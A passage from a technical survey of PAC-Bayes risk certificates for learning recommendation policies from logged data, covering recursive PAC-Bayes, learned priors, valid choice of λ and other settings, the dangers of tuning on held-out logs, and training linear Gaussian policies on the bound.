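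With contexts, the prior learned from part of the data gave a better certificate and a better policy than a standard Gaussian prior. The private prior did no better than the standard one, because once $\eta$ was large enough to make it informative, the penalty cancelled the benefit. Two further bounds, which apply only to Gibbs posteriors and replace the divergence with a limit on how much the sample can affect the posterior, were tightest when the posterior had learned almost nothing. One of them averaged about 3.8 on a cost scale where any bound of 0 or more is vacuous. The survey left out the localised bound here because its divergence was too hard to compute.

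This supports splitting the data when the set of rules is large, although the simulations covered only one problem size. They also used uniform logging, so they could not test how useful the logging policy is as a prior.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

The service could also split the log into several chunks, learn a prior on the first, update it on the second, use the result as the prior for the third, and so on. But the final bound would count only the last chunk, so it would lose the confidence gained from the earlier ones. It would treat a prior learned from 9,000 visits exactly like one learned from 90. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compare this loss to a leaky pipeline.

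*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits the risk as well as the data, so the data used to learn the prior still count towards the bound. The method starts with two chunks of data, $S_1$ and $S_2$, a data-free prior $Q_0$, and losses between 0 and 1. The service learns $Q_1$ from $S_1$. Relative to $Q_0$, $Q_1$ is a posterior, and a posterior may depend on any of the data. The bound on the risk of $Q_1$ can therefore use both chunks, and it divides by $n$, their combined size.

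The service next learns $Q_2$, using $Q_1$ as the prior. For a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$R(\pi_{Q_2}) = \big[R(\pi_{Q_2}) - \gamma R(\pi_{Q_1})\big] + \gamma R(\pi_{Q_1}).$$

The bracketed term is an excess loss, the new policy's loss minus a scaled-down version of the old policy's loss. Since $Q_1$ doesn't depend on $S_2$, a PAC-Bayes bound computed on $S_2$ limits this term, with $\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\|Q_1)$ as its divergence. The bound on the loss of $Q_1$, computed on all the data, limits the other term.

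With $T$ chunks the service repeats this at every stage. Stage $t$ learns $Q_t$ from the first $t$ chunks and bounds its excess loss on chunks $t$ to $T$. If $E_t$ is that bound, the certificate follows the recursion

$$B_t = E_t + \gamma_t B_{t-1},$$

and each stage takes a share $\delta/T$ of the failure probability. Each $\gamma_t$ may depend only on earlier chunks, although the service may also pick from a grid with a union bound.

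The gain depends on the excess loss having a small variance and on using a bound that takes advantage of this. Suppose the old and new rules are wrong on the same 10% of examples and $\gamma = 1/2$. The excess loss is 0 on 90% of the examples and 1/2 on the rest, so its variance is 0.0225, a quarter of the variance of the loss. But the excess loss can range from −1/2 to 1, and the ordinary kl bound, rescaled to that range, would allow for a variance of 0.52. Wu and colleagues break the excess loss into three yes-or-no questions: whether it is at least 0, whether it is at least $1-\gamma$, and whether it is 1. They apply the kl bound to each question and add up the results.

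They tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, each with 60,000 training examples. They used neural networks with Gaussian distributions over the weights, set $\gamma_t = 1/2$ throughout and averaged five runs. Early chunks were as small as 469 images, and the last chunk always contained half the data.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
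|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior, all data counted | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior learned on half | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Prior learned on half, excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

In the eight-stage recursion on MNIST, the certificate after the first stage was 0.612, which is nearly useless, but each later stage halved its contribution, so it adds only 0.005 to the final value. The second stage moved about 1,800 nats from its prior and the eighth only about 18. The gains were running out by the eighth stage, which lowered the certificate from 0.166 to 0.158. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a further stage lowers the certificate only if its excess-loss bound is less than half of the previous certificate.

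With two stages, the recursion gave a looser certificate than the older excess-loss method, which measures excess against a single fixed classifier whose own bound has no divergence term. The certificates were also weaker than the 0.031 that Dziugaite and colleagues certified on MNIST, though the networks and training procedures differ. The results do suggest that, with the same training recipe, more stages improve both the policy and the certificate. These tests covered only classifiers, but the decomposition works for any loss, and *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies it to policies for locomotion tasks. Importance-weighted costs take many more than four values, so a service would need a different variance-sensitive bound for the excess loss.

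### Is a learned prior a held-out set under another name?

If the bound counts only half of the log, the service seems to have held that half out, despite the promise of a guarantee without a validation or test set. The table shows how each half is used.

| Method | First half of the log | Second half of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | trains the policy | measures the policy |
| Prior learned on the first half | trains the prior and the posterior | trains and measures the posterior |
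| Recursive, two stages | trains both, measures the prior | trains the posterior, measures both |
| Logging policy as prior | trains and measures the posterior | trains and measures the posterior |

The objection is partly right. The first half no longer counts towards measuring the posterior, and if the service learns nothing from the second half, the posterior equals the prior and the divergence is zero. Foong and colleagues point out that the PAC-Bayes-kl bound then reduces to a standard test-set bound with an extra $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. In the streaming example with 5,000 counted visits, the square-root form has a penalty of 0.028, against 0.017 for an ordinary test-set confidence bound.

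Unlike a test set, the second half of the data can also train the policy. Moving the policy 50 nats from the prior raises the penalty from 0.028 to 0.076, so it improves the certificate only if it lowers the empirical risk by more than 0.048.

Dziugaite and colleagues accept that someone who wants only the tightest certificate should train on most of the data and keep a small test set. They are interested in why trained networks do well on new data. A test set can confirm that a network does well, but a bound with a learned prior relates that performance to how well the final weights can be predicted from the early part of training.

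## Setting the bound's parameters without a validation set

Besides the prior, a certificate depends on the free parameter of a bound such as Catoni's and on settings of the risk estimate, such as the clipping level. People who learn policies from logs have usually chosen these values on held-out data. A valid bound can replace most of that tuning if we accept a slightly looser bound, and we can calculate how much looser it will be.

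### Penalties tuned on held-out logs

The usual method borrows the shape of a bound and tunes its constants. Swaminathan and Joachims introduced the best-known version in 2015. Their objective, called sample variance penalisation, is

$$\hat R_n^\tau(\pi) + \lambda\sqrt{\hat V_n(\pi)/n},$$

where $\hat V_n$ is the sample variance of the weighted costs. A policy that owes its low estimate to a few heavily weighted visits has a high variance, so its penalty is larger. The original bound also contained a measure of how rich the set of policies is, which nobody can compute even for simple sets, and $\lambda$ stands in for it. London and Sandler penalise distance from the logging policy's parameters $\theta_0$ instead:

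$$\hat R_n^\tau(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

The second term is the divergence between two Gaussians of equal width, up to a constant. The bound behind this objective can be computed but is often too loose to use directly, so $\lambda$ again becomes a free weight. In both cases the service splits its log, trains one policy for each candidate $\lambda$ on one part, and keeps the policy with the best importance-weighted estimate on the other part.

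Sakhi and colleagues raise three objections to tuning $\lambda$ on held-out data. First, the tuned objective no longer bounds the risk, so minimising it gives no guarantee, and the learned policy may be worse than the logging policy. Second, the final choice relies on the same noisy estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against. Third, the held-out visits are not used to train the policy, and each value of $\lambda$ needs its own training run.

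The noise in held-out risk estimates is easy to underestimate. Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly among ten films, and the service holds out 2,000 visits to compare 20 deterministic policies, each with a true risk of −0.40. Each visit then contributes −10 to a policy's estimate with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise. The standard error of each estimate is 0.044, four times what it would be if the service knew every visitor's reaction to every film. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about −0.48, which is 0.08 below the true risk. Candidates trained on the same data resemble one another, which shrinks this gap but does not eliminate it.

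### When tuning makes the policy worse

Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, measured this effect in a simulation with ten actions. They varied how strongly the logging policy favoured the better actions. They trained a reward model on 1,000 logged decisions and turned it into a randomised policy. A standard search program then tried 1,000 combinations of settings, such as the type of model and how sharply the policy favours the highest-scoring action. It scored each combination on another 1,000 logged decisions with plain importance weights. The search started from the logging policy, so it could always have kept that policy.

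The validation score rose steadily in every case. With a moderately good logging policy, the true performance did not improve. With a very good one, the search ended with a policy significantly worse than the logging policy, although its validation score had improved substantially. The service could not have detected this before deployment. Random search raised the validation score less than the search program did, but it found a better policy in this last case.

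The danger is probably greatest with a good logging policy because it rarely tries anything but the best actions. In the sharpest setting, it is about 400 times less likely to choose an action whose success rate is 0.3 below the best one's. A candidate policy that favours such an action has importance weights in the hundreds, and one or two lucky successes can rank that candidate first. A good logging policy also leaves less room for improvement to offset such mistakes.

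Part of the explanation needs no simulation. Let $\theta^*$ be the best setting in truth and $\hat\theta$ the one with the lowest validation estimate. If each estimate is unbiased, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\hat R(\hat\theta)] \;\le\; R(\theta^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(\hat\theta)].$$

The estimate at $\hat\theta$ is by definition no higher than the estimate at $\theta^*$, and no setting truly beats $\theta^*$. The validation estimate of the chosen policy is therefore better, on average, than the service could have achieved with any setting. Saito and Nomura also show that the damage depends on how heavy-tailed the estimation errors are, because a more effective search finds more of the extreme errors. They propose a more conservative validation score and a term that rewards imitating the logging policy, and report that these help most where ordinary tuning is unsafe. Both corrections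 move the choice in the same direction as a bound would.

Sakhi and colleagues cite two earlier sets of experiments on real data, one by London and Sandler, in which sample variance penalisation failed to improve on the logging policy.

### Where validation is still the better choice

These failures come from small held-out sets, large weights and many candidates. If the service has ten million visits and holds out one million, the standard error in the example above falls from 0.044 to 0.002, and the best of 20 estimates is too optimistic by only about 0.004. Losing a tenth of the training visits hardly matters at that size. The service can also keep a guarantee. Because the 20 candidates do not depend on the held-out visits, it can compute an ordinary confidence bound for each, with no divergence term. A union bound adds $\ln 20 = 3.0$ nats and makes the guarantee hold for whichever candidate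 the service picks. Tuning can also work on smaller data. London and Sandler found that their penalty beat an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters whenever the logging policy was better than uniform.

Validation also estimates the risk itself, whereas minimising a loose bound can select the wrong policy. A service that uses a bound to choose its settings therefore needs a tight one. Alquier warns that if a bound is not tight, the $\lambda$ that minimises it will probably not perform well in practice. Suppose there are a million rules with a uniform prior, and the service knows the loss of each on 10,000 visits. One rule has made 80 errors, ten thousand others have made 150 each, and the rest are much worse. Putting all the weight on the best rule gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, and spreading it over the ten thousand gives 4.6. The square-root bound is 0.041 for the best rule and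 0.040 for the spread-out posterior, so minimising it selects a policy with nearly twice as many errors. The inverted kl bound is 0.015 for the best rule and 0.022 for the spread-out posterior, so minimising it selects the best rule.

### Why λ cannot follow the data

Minimising the fixed-$\lambda$ bound over $\lambda$ after training is invalid because the search can pick a value whose bound does not hold on this log. The same is true of the Catoni bound's $\beta$.

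The Hoeffding-based bound shows where the dependence comes from. Its penalty is $\lambda/(8n) + [\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)]/\lambda$, which is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \sqrt{8n\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)\right]}.$$

With 10,000 visits and $\delta=0.05$, the best $\lambda$ is about 2,060 for a posterior 50 nats from the prior and 6,340 for one at 500 nats. The service learns the divergence only by training, so it can't set $\lambda$ to its best value in advance unless the divergence is already known. In Alquier's example, the prior is uniform over $M$ rules and the posterior is concentrated on a single rule, so the divergence is always $\ln M$. The best $\lambda$ then does not depend on the data, and the service can use it.

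At $\lambda^*$ the two parts of the penalty are equal. If $\lambda$ is too large or too small by a factor of $c$, one part grows by $c$ and the other shrinks by $c$, so the penalty is multiplied by $(c + 1/c)/2$. A factor of 2 raises the penalty by 25%, and a factor of 10 makes it about five times as large. The service therefore needs only a coarse search for $\lambda$.

### What a valid choice of λ costs

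**Fixing λ from the sample size.** The best $\lambda$ per visit shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the service can set it to $1/\sqrt n$ before seeing the log. This adds nothing to the bound, and the penalty still shrinks at the right rate. But this choice doesn't depend on the divergence, so $\lambda$ can be many times too small.

The service can choose $\lambda$ from a grid of $m$ values fixed in advance, giving each a failure probability of $\delta/m$ and using whichever gives the lowest bound. This adds $\ln m$ nats to the bound's complexity term, or 4.6 for 100 values. The spacing of the values matters more than their number. Alquier compares the grid $1, 2, \dots, n$, which adds $\ln n$ nats, with the powers of $e$ between 1 and $n$, which add about $\ln\ln n$. At 10,000 visits, the first adds 9.2 nats and the second 2.3. If the best $\lambda$ lies within the range of the second grid, some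 grid value is within a factor of $\sqrt e$ of it, so the penalty is at most 13% larger than with the best $\lambda$.

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds for every $\lambda$ at once, so it needs no list of candidate values or preset range. This adds $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ nats to the complexity term, or 6.1 nats at 50,000 visits. A grid of 100 values adds less once there are more than 2,500 visits, but the difference is small.

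The table applies these to the example from the section on logged decisions, which has ten actions, uniform logging, 50,000 visits, $\tau=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and an estimated cost of −0.60. The Catoni and logarithmic smoothing bounds coincide under uniform logging, and $\lambda$ is on the per-visit scale of the logarithmic smoothing bound.

| How λ is set | Added nats | Bound at 50 nats | Bound at 500 nats |
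|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $1/\sqrt n = 0.0045$ | 0 | −0.350 | +1.656 |
| Grid of 11 values, $e^k/n$ for $k = 0$ to 10 | 2.4 | −0.495 | −0.304 |
| Grid of 100 closely spaced values | 4.6 | −0.493 | −0.320 |
| kl form | 6.1 | −0.491 | −0.319 |
| Best λ in hindsight (invalid) | 0 | −0.497 | −0.321 |

All the methods that search for a parameter value loosen the bound very little here, while the fixed value loses a good part of the guarantee at 50 nats and all of it at 500. The ranking can change when the divergence is small. With ten actions, no context and a uniform prior, the divergence is at most 2.3 nats, and with 1,000 decisions the kl form's 4.1 extra nats would exceed it. But the service knows the 2.3-nat limit in advance, so it can fix a nearly ideal $\lambda$ without adding a search penalty to the bound.

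A grid of $\lambda$ values is still useful where no kl form exists. The Bernstein-type bound for logged decisions includes such a grid, and a logarithmic smoothing bound can use one too, although there each $\lambda$ also gives a different estimate of the risk. A service that already sets aside part of its log to learn the prior can choose $\lambda$ on that part too, instead of using a grid. The bound excludes those visits, so this choice adds no further penalty.

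### Alternating between λ and the posterior

The kl bound has no formula for the risk, which makes it awkward to minimise over $Q$. Thiemann and co-authors, in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (2016), replace it with an expression that brings $\lambda$ back but keeps the guarantee for every $\lambda$. Write $x$ for the right side of the kl bound, $r$ for the empirical risk and $p$ for the true risk, on the loss scale. The relaxation $\mathrm{kl}(r,p)\ge(p-r)^2/(2p)$ gives $p - r \le \sqrt{2px}$. For any $\lambda>0$, the square root is at most $\lambda p/2 + x/\lambda$. Solving for $p$ gives, for all $Q$ and all $\lambda$ between 0 and 2 at once,

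$$R(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-\lambda/2} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}.$$

This is the PAC-Bayes-λ bound. It follows algebraically from the kl bound, which is the only step that can fail, so the service can choose $\lambda$ freely.

For a fixed $\lambda$ the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior, with weights proportional to $P(d)\,e^{-\lambda n \hat R_n(d)}$. For a fixed posterior the best $\lambda$ is

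$$\lambda = \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+\dfrac{2nr}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}}},$$

which is always below 1. The algorithm applies the two formulas in turn. Take 1,000 rules with a uniform prior and 1,000 examples. One rule makes 100 errors, nine make 110, ninety make 130 and the rest make 300. Starting at $\lambda=1$, the posterior puts practically all its weight on the best rule, and the bound is 0.228. Updating $\lambda$ to 0.41 lowers it to 0.169. The next posterior gives 13% of its weight to the nine runners-up, $\lambda$ moves to 0.40, and the bound is 0.168. Further rounds barely change it.

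No step can raise the bound, so the procedure converges. It might converge to a local minimum, because the bound is convex in $Q$ and in $\lambda$ separately but not jointly. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* points out that joint convexity is sufficient but not necessary for reaching the global minimum. Thiemann and co-authors prove that the procedure reaches it if, over the relevant range of $\lambda$, the Gibbs posterior does not spread its weight over rules with very different numbers of errors. The precise condition is that $\lambda^2$ times the variance of the error count under the posterior stays below twice the divergence plus $2\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. In the example, the first quantity is about 2 and the second about 27.

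The relaxation is looser than the kl bound, so it is better to use it only for training and then compute the certificate for the learned posterior from the tighter bound. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) takes this approach. Its bound has the divergence under a square root, which may make the bound non-convex, so the paper replaces the root with $\sqrt x = \min_\lambda\{x/(2\lambda)+\lambda/2\}$, optimises the posterior and $\lambda$ alternately, and evaluates the original inequality at the final posterior.

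The relaxation also suits losses near 0, and scaled losses from logged decisions are near 1. In the ten-action example at 500 nats, the PAC-Bayes-λ bound gives +0.89, which is vacuous. The same argument applied to the mirror-image relaxation for losses near 1 gives, with $\kappa$ again for the right side of the kl bound,

$$R(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)\hat R_n^\tau(\pi_Q) + \frac{\kappa}{\tau\lambda}$$

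for all $\lambda>0$. At the best $\lambda$, which is 0.58 in the example, this is the same −0.25 that the relaxation gave before. It is as easy to alternate, since the estimate and the divergence each enter linearly.

### Parameter-free bounds for offline bandits

A grid over $\lambda$ has to cover a range of values, and the kl form has a term that grows with $n$. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, by Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund, avoids both by building the grid over the divergence instead. The bound starts from Hoeffding's inequality for unclipped importance weights, with every logging probability at least $\varepsilon$. For a fixed $\lambda$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $Q$,

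$$|R(\pi_Q)-\hat R_n(\pi_Q)| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{8n\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The proof then divides the possible posteriors into bands, with band $k$ containing those whose divergence is between $k-1$ and $k$ nats. Each band has its own $\lambda_k$, which is the best value for a divergence of $k$ and so involves no data. Band $k$ also gets its own share of the failure probability, $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ (here $\pi$ is the number), and these shares add up to $\delta$. A union bound makes all the bands hold at once. After training, the service looks up the band its posterior falls in. Since $k$ is less than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+1$, the deviation is at most

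$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + 1 + \ln\!\big(\pi^2(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+1)^2/(3\delta)\big)}{2n}}.$$

The paper simplifies this to $\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(4\pi/(3\delta))]/n}$. The shares of $\delta$ printed in the paper omit a factor of $\pi$ and add up to more than $\delta$, but the simplification is loose enough that the final inequality still holds.

The rate in $n$ is the same as with the best $\lambda$ in hindsight, with no logarithm of $n$, but this does not help at realistic sample sizes. Before the simplification, the bands add about $1.5+2\ln(\mathrm{KL}+1)$ nats, or 9.4 at a divergence of 50, and the kl form's $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ exceeds that only beyond 30 million visits. The simplification then multiplies the penalty by up to about $\sqrt2$. In the ten-action example at 500 nats, the simplified bound is +0.40, against −0.32 for the inverted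 kl bound. Most of that gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the largest possible variance for the weighted costs.

The paper's second bound uses Bernstein's inequality and improves the dependence on the smallest logging probability from $1/\varepsilon$ to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, but the printed version has errors. Its condition on the divergence excludes every posterior unless $n\varepsilon$ is below about 0.25 ($n\varepsilon$ is 5,000 in the example). Its leading constant is also smaller than that of the hindsight bound, although this technique cannot improve on the hindsight bound. The survey by Flynn and colleagues gives the correct range for Bernstein's inequality, $\lambda$ up to $n\varepsilon$. With that range, the argument holds for divergences up to roughly $1.4\,n\varepsilon$, with a larger constant and the same rate. The band technique is sound and would also work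 with tighter inequalities.

### The settings that remain

Setting $\lambda$ this way removes one parameter, but a training run has many others. How the service may choose each one depends on its role in the proof. The service can use the training data to tune any setting that affects only which posterior training produces, without weakening the guarantee. If a setting changes the prior, the estimate or the bound, the service has to fix it before seeing the data or loosen the bound to account for the choice.

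| Setting | How the service may choose it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior's centre and width | on the training data | none |
| Learning rate, batch size, stopping time | on the training data | none |
| λ or β | grid, or the kl form | 2.4 to 6.1 nats at 50,000 visits |
| Clipping level $\tau$ | fixed beforehand, or union bound | 2.3 nats for 10 values |
| Control variate $\xi$ | fixed beforehand, or union bound | 0.7 nats for 2 values |
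| Prior width | fixed beforehand, or union bound | 4.6 nats for 100 values |
| Architecture | fixed beforehand, or union bound | $\ln(1/p_j)$ for architecture $j$ |
| Which bound to report | fixed beforehand, or union bound | 1.4 nats for 4 bounds |
| Failure probability $\delta$ | fixed beforehand | none |

**Learning rate and stopping time.** The service can train with fifty learning rates, compute the bound after every pass through the data and keep the lowest value, because the bound already covers all of these posteriors. A neural network's random initial weights often also serve as the prior's centre. In that case, choosing the best of five random starts means choosing among five priors, which adds 1.6 nats to the bound's complexity term. Settings used to train a prior on the first part of a log need no such correction only if the service judges them on that part.

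**Clipping level.** Each $\tau$ gives a different estimate, so picking the one with the lowest bound requires a union bound. London and Sandler prove a version of their bound that holds for all $\tau$ at once, so $\tau$ could be, for example, the tenth percentile of the logged probabilities. This version adds only $\ln(2/\tau)$ to the logarithmic term, which is 3.0 nats at $\tau=0.1$, but its constants are larger, and in the ten-action example at 500 nats the penalty doubles from 1.6 to 3.2. A union bound over a list of ten values would add 2.3 nats and move the Catoni bound by less than 0.001. The service can also set $\tau$ without a union bound by using anything it knew before collecting the log, such as the logging policy's own probabilities or the number of actions. Sakhi and colleagues use $\tau=1/K$ for $K$ actions throughout.

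In the Bernstein-type bound, setting the control variate parameter $\xi$ to $-1/2$ makes the variance term smallest and counts half of the clipping bias. Setting $\xi=0$ removes the bias term but makes the variance factor four times as large, and $\xi=-1$ is worst on both. Fixing $\xi=-1/2$ in advance is therefore reasonable, and trying both $-1/2$ and $0$ loosens the bound only slightly.

**Prior width.** London and Sandler require a width chosen in advance, and Sakhi and colleagues set it to 1. As the example with a distant prior showed, a grid of widths is usually worth the penalty it adds to the bound. According to Flynn and colleagues, earlier work on PAC-Bayes bounds used such grids to let the variance of a Gaussian prior depend on the data.

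**Architecture.** Alquier treats several models as one large set of rules and gives the prior of model $j$ a share $p_j$, as with a list of priors. The service trains a posterior within each model, adds $\ln(1/p_j)$ to its divergence and keeps the model with the lowest bound. If the service expects a linear policy to suffice, it could give that policy half the total, which adds 0.7 nats, and give a large network 1%, which adds 4.6. Unlike a grid over $\lambda$, this still needs one training run per model, so the objection about computing time applies here as much as it does to validation. A network that turns a visitor's history into features is part of every rule, so if the service trained it on the same log, it has used the data to choose the set of rules. The network has to be trained on other data, or on a part of the log that the bound does not count.

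Sakhi and colleagues describe their method as free of additional hyperparameters. It has no penalty weight to tune, but their experiments fix the clipping level, the prior width, the learning rate (0.001) and the number of passes through the data (100) by convention. A service can instead search over settings while loosening the bound only slightly. Ten clipping levels, two control variates and 100 prior widths make 2,000 combinations, and a union bound over them adds 7.6 nats to the complexity term. This increases the square-root penalty by less than 1% at a divergence of 500 nats and by about 6% at 50 nats.

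## Training a policy on the bound

After fixing its prior and settings, the service trains by minimising the bound over posteriors, and the bound's minimum value is the guarantee. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Before looking at the log, fix the prior $P$, the failure probability $\delta$ and every setting that changes the estimate, such as the clipping level. Reserve a small extra failure probability, $\delta'$, for step 6.
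2. Choose a family of posteriors that is easy to sample from and has a formula for its divergence from $P$. Start at $Q = P$.
3. For each logged visit, compute the probability that $\pi_Q$ gives to the film the service showed. These probabilities give the estimated risk, and the estimate and the divergence give the bound.
4. Move the parameters of $Q$ a small step down the gradient of the bound, update $\lambda$ or $\beta$, and return to step 3.
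5. After many passes through the log, keep the posterior with the lowest value.
6. Recompute the bound for that posterior with a correction for any random sampling in step 3. The result is the certificate.
7. Deploy the new policy if its certificate is below the current policy's risk.

Every logged visit is used for both training and the certificate. Step 3 is the difficult part. For a general $Q$, the probability of a film is the share of rules drawn from $Q$ that choose it. The service could estimate this by drawing 32 rules and counting, but a film with probability 0.001 would get a count of zero 97% of the time. Counts also provide no useful gradient for step 4, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves them unchanged. A general method can estimate the gradient from such draws, but it is very noisy. The usual solution is to choose a family of posteriors for which the probability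 has a simple form.

### Linear Gaussian policies

Sakhi and colleagues use such a family in their 2023 experiments. A fixed function maps each visitor to $p$ numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. A deterministic rule has a vector of $p$ weights $\theta_a$ for each film $a$ and shows the film with the highest score $\phi(x)^\top\theta_a$. Under the posterior, all $pK$ weights are independent Gaussians with free means $\mu$ and one shared standard deviation $\sigma$.

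For one visitor, the score of film $a$ is a linear combination of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian with mean $\phi(x)^\top\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\phi(x)\|$. Each film has its own weights, so the scores are independent. The probability of showing film $a$ is therefore the probability that its score exceeds the other $K-1$ scores.

To compute it, first suppose we know the noise in film $a$'s own score, $\varepsilon$, measured in standard deviations. Film $a$ then beats a rival $b$ with probability $\Phi(\varepsilon+\Delta_b)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and

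$$\Delta_b = \frac{\phi(x)^\top(\mu_a-\mu_b)}{\sigma\|\phi(x)\|}$$

is the gap between the two mean scores in units of noise. Given $\varepsilon$, the contests with different rivals are independent, so we multiply their probabilities and then average over $\varepsilon$:

$$\pi_Q(a\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\Big[\prod_{b\neq a}\Phi(\varepsilon+\Delta_b)\Big].$$

This is a one-dimensional integral, however many weights the policy has.

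Suppose three films have mean scores 1, 0 and 0, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The integral gives the first film probability 0.634 and each of the others 0.183. Halving $\sigma$ doubles the gaps between the means relative to the noise and raises the first film's probability to 0.866. It also narrows the distribution of every weight, which adds 318 nats to the divergence with 1,000 weights and a prior of width 1.

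The gradient has the same form. For a rival $b$,

$$\frac{\partial \pi_Q(a\mid x)}{\partial \Delta_b} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\Phi'(\varepsilon+\Delta_b)\prod_{b'\neq a,b}\Phi(\varepsilon+\Delta_{b'})\Big],$$

and the chain rule carries it back to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Raising the probability of film $a$ means moving $\mu_a$ towards the visitor's features and the rivals' means away from them. The push is strongest against rivals with similar scores, because the normal density $\Phi'$ peaks at zero.

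At deployment, the service can draw one Gaussian score per film and show the film with the highest score, instead of drawing all the weights. A given visitor's probability of seeing each film is the same either way.

### What the gradient trades off

With a formula for the probabilities, training looks much like weighted classification. Take the logarithmic smoothing bound with $\lambda$ fixed. It falls exactly when the following sum falls:

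$$-\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\pi_Q(a_i\mid x_i) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\lambda}, \qquad w_i = \frac1\lambda\ln\left(1+\frac{\lambda|c_i|}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Each finished film pulls the policy towards showing that film to similar visitors, and abandoned films drop out of the objective because their cost is 0. In the ten-action example with $\lambda=0.09$, a finished film has a weight of 7.1 and the penalty is 11.1 per nat of divergence from the prior. One more nat therefore improves the objective if it adds at least 1.6 to the sum of the new policy's probabilities for the finished films. The log has 5,000 finished films, and their probabilities add up to 500 under the uniform logging policy and 3,000 under the learned policy, which has an estimated cost of −0.60.

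The objective is a sum over visits plus a term that does not depend on the log, so the service can train on small random batches and the gradient is still correct on average. The same is true of the Catoni form when $\beta$ is fixed. Sakhi and colleagues train $\beta$ along with $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For their Bernstein-type bound, they pick the best $\lambda$ from a grid of 100 values at every step.

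### Why the Gaussian replaced the softmax

London and Sandler used mixed logit policies, which draw the weights from a Gaussian and then choose a film at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its score (a softmax). Choosing by softmax is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.28 to each score and taking the highest. Shrinking the posterior therefore removes the noise in the weights but not the noise from the softmax.

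Suppose there are two films with mean scores 1 and 0. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the linear Gaussian policy always shows the first film, while the mixed logit policy shows it only 73% of the time. To show it 99% of the time, the mixed logit policy would need a gap of 4.6 between the scores, which moves the means away from the prior and increases the divergence. The best possible policy is deterministic, so Sakhi and colleagues conclude that mixed logit policies always give worse results for a given number of examples.

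The argument doesn't support "always". Shrinking $\sigma$ to zero makes the divergence infinite for both families, so with finite logged data the learned policy stays random in both. The same $Q$ has the same divergence in both families but gives a less decisive policy in the mixed logit family. The experiments don't settle this, because they compare the families only under the McAllester form of the bound, which failed with both.

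The Gaussian family also creates a small mismatch with the logging policy. In these experiments the logging policy is a softmax with weights $\mu_0$, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on the same weights. The prior's policy adds noise of size $\|\phi(x)\|$ to the scores, whereas the softmax adds noise of size 1.28, so a posterior with zero divergence from the prior does not quite reproduce the logging policy.

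### Recomputing the certificate

The bound needs the exact empirical risk of $\pi_Q$, and a service that estimates it from random draws may get a number that is too low. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, use a correction that goes back to John Langford and Rich Caruana. Draw $N$ rules from the trained posterior, and let $\tilde r$ be the average of their empirical losses. Write $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q\mid c)$ for the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)\le c$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$,

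$$R(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\tilde r\,\Big|\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{N}\right)\Big|\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The inner inversion gives an upper limit on the empirical risk, and the outer one is the ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Clerico and colleagues set $\delta'=0.01$ and use $N=150{,}000$ draws. For a classifier with an empirical error of 0.028, the inner step adds 0.0014, compared with 0.0057 for 10,000 draws.

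The service has to use fresh draws, because the posterior has already adapted to those used in training. The same problem arises if it computes a rough certificate for many candidates and reports the lowest. Clerico and colleagues compared training runs using 10,000 draws each, then recomputed the certificates of the selected runs with 150,000.

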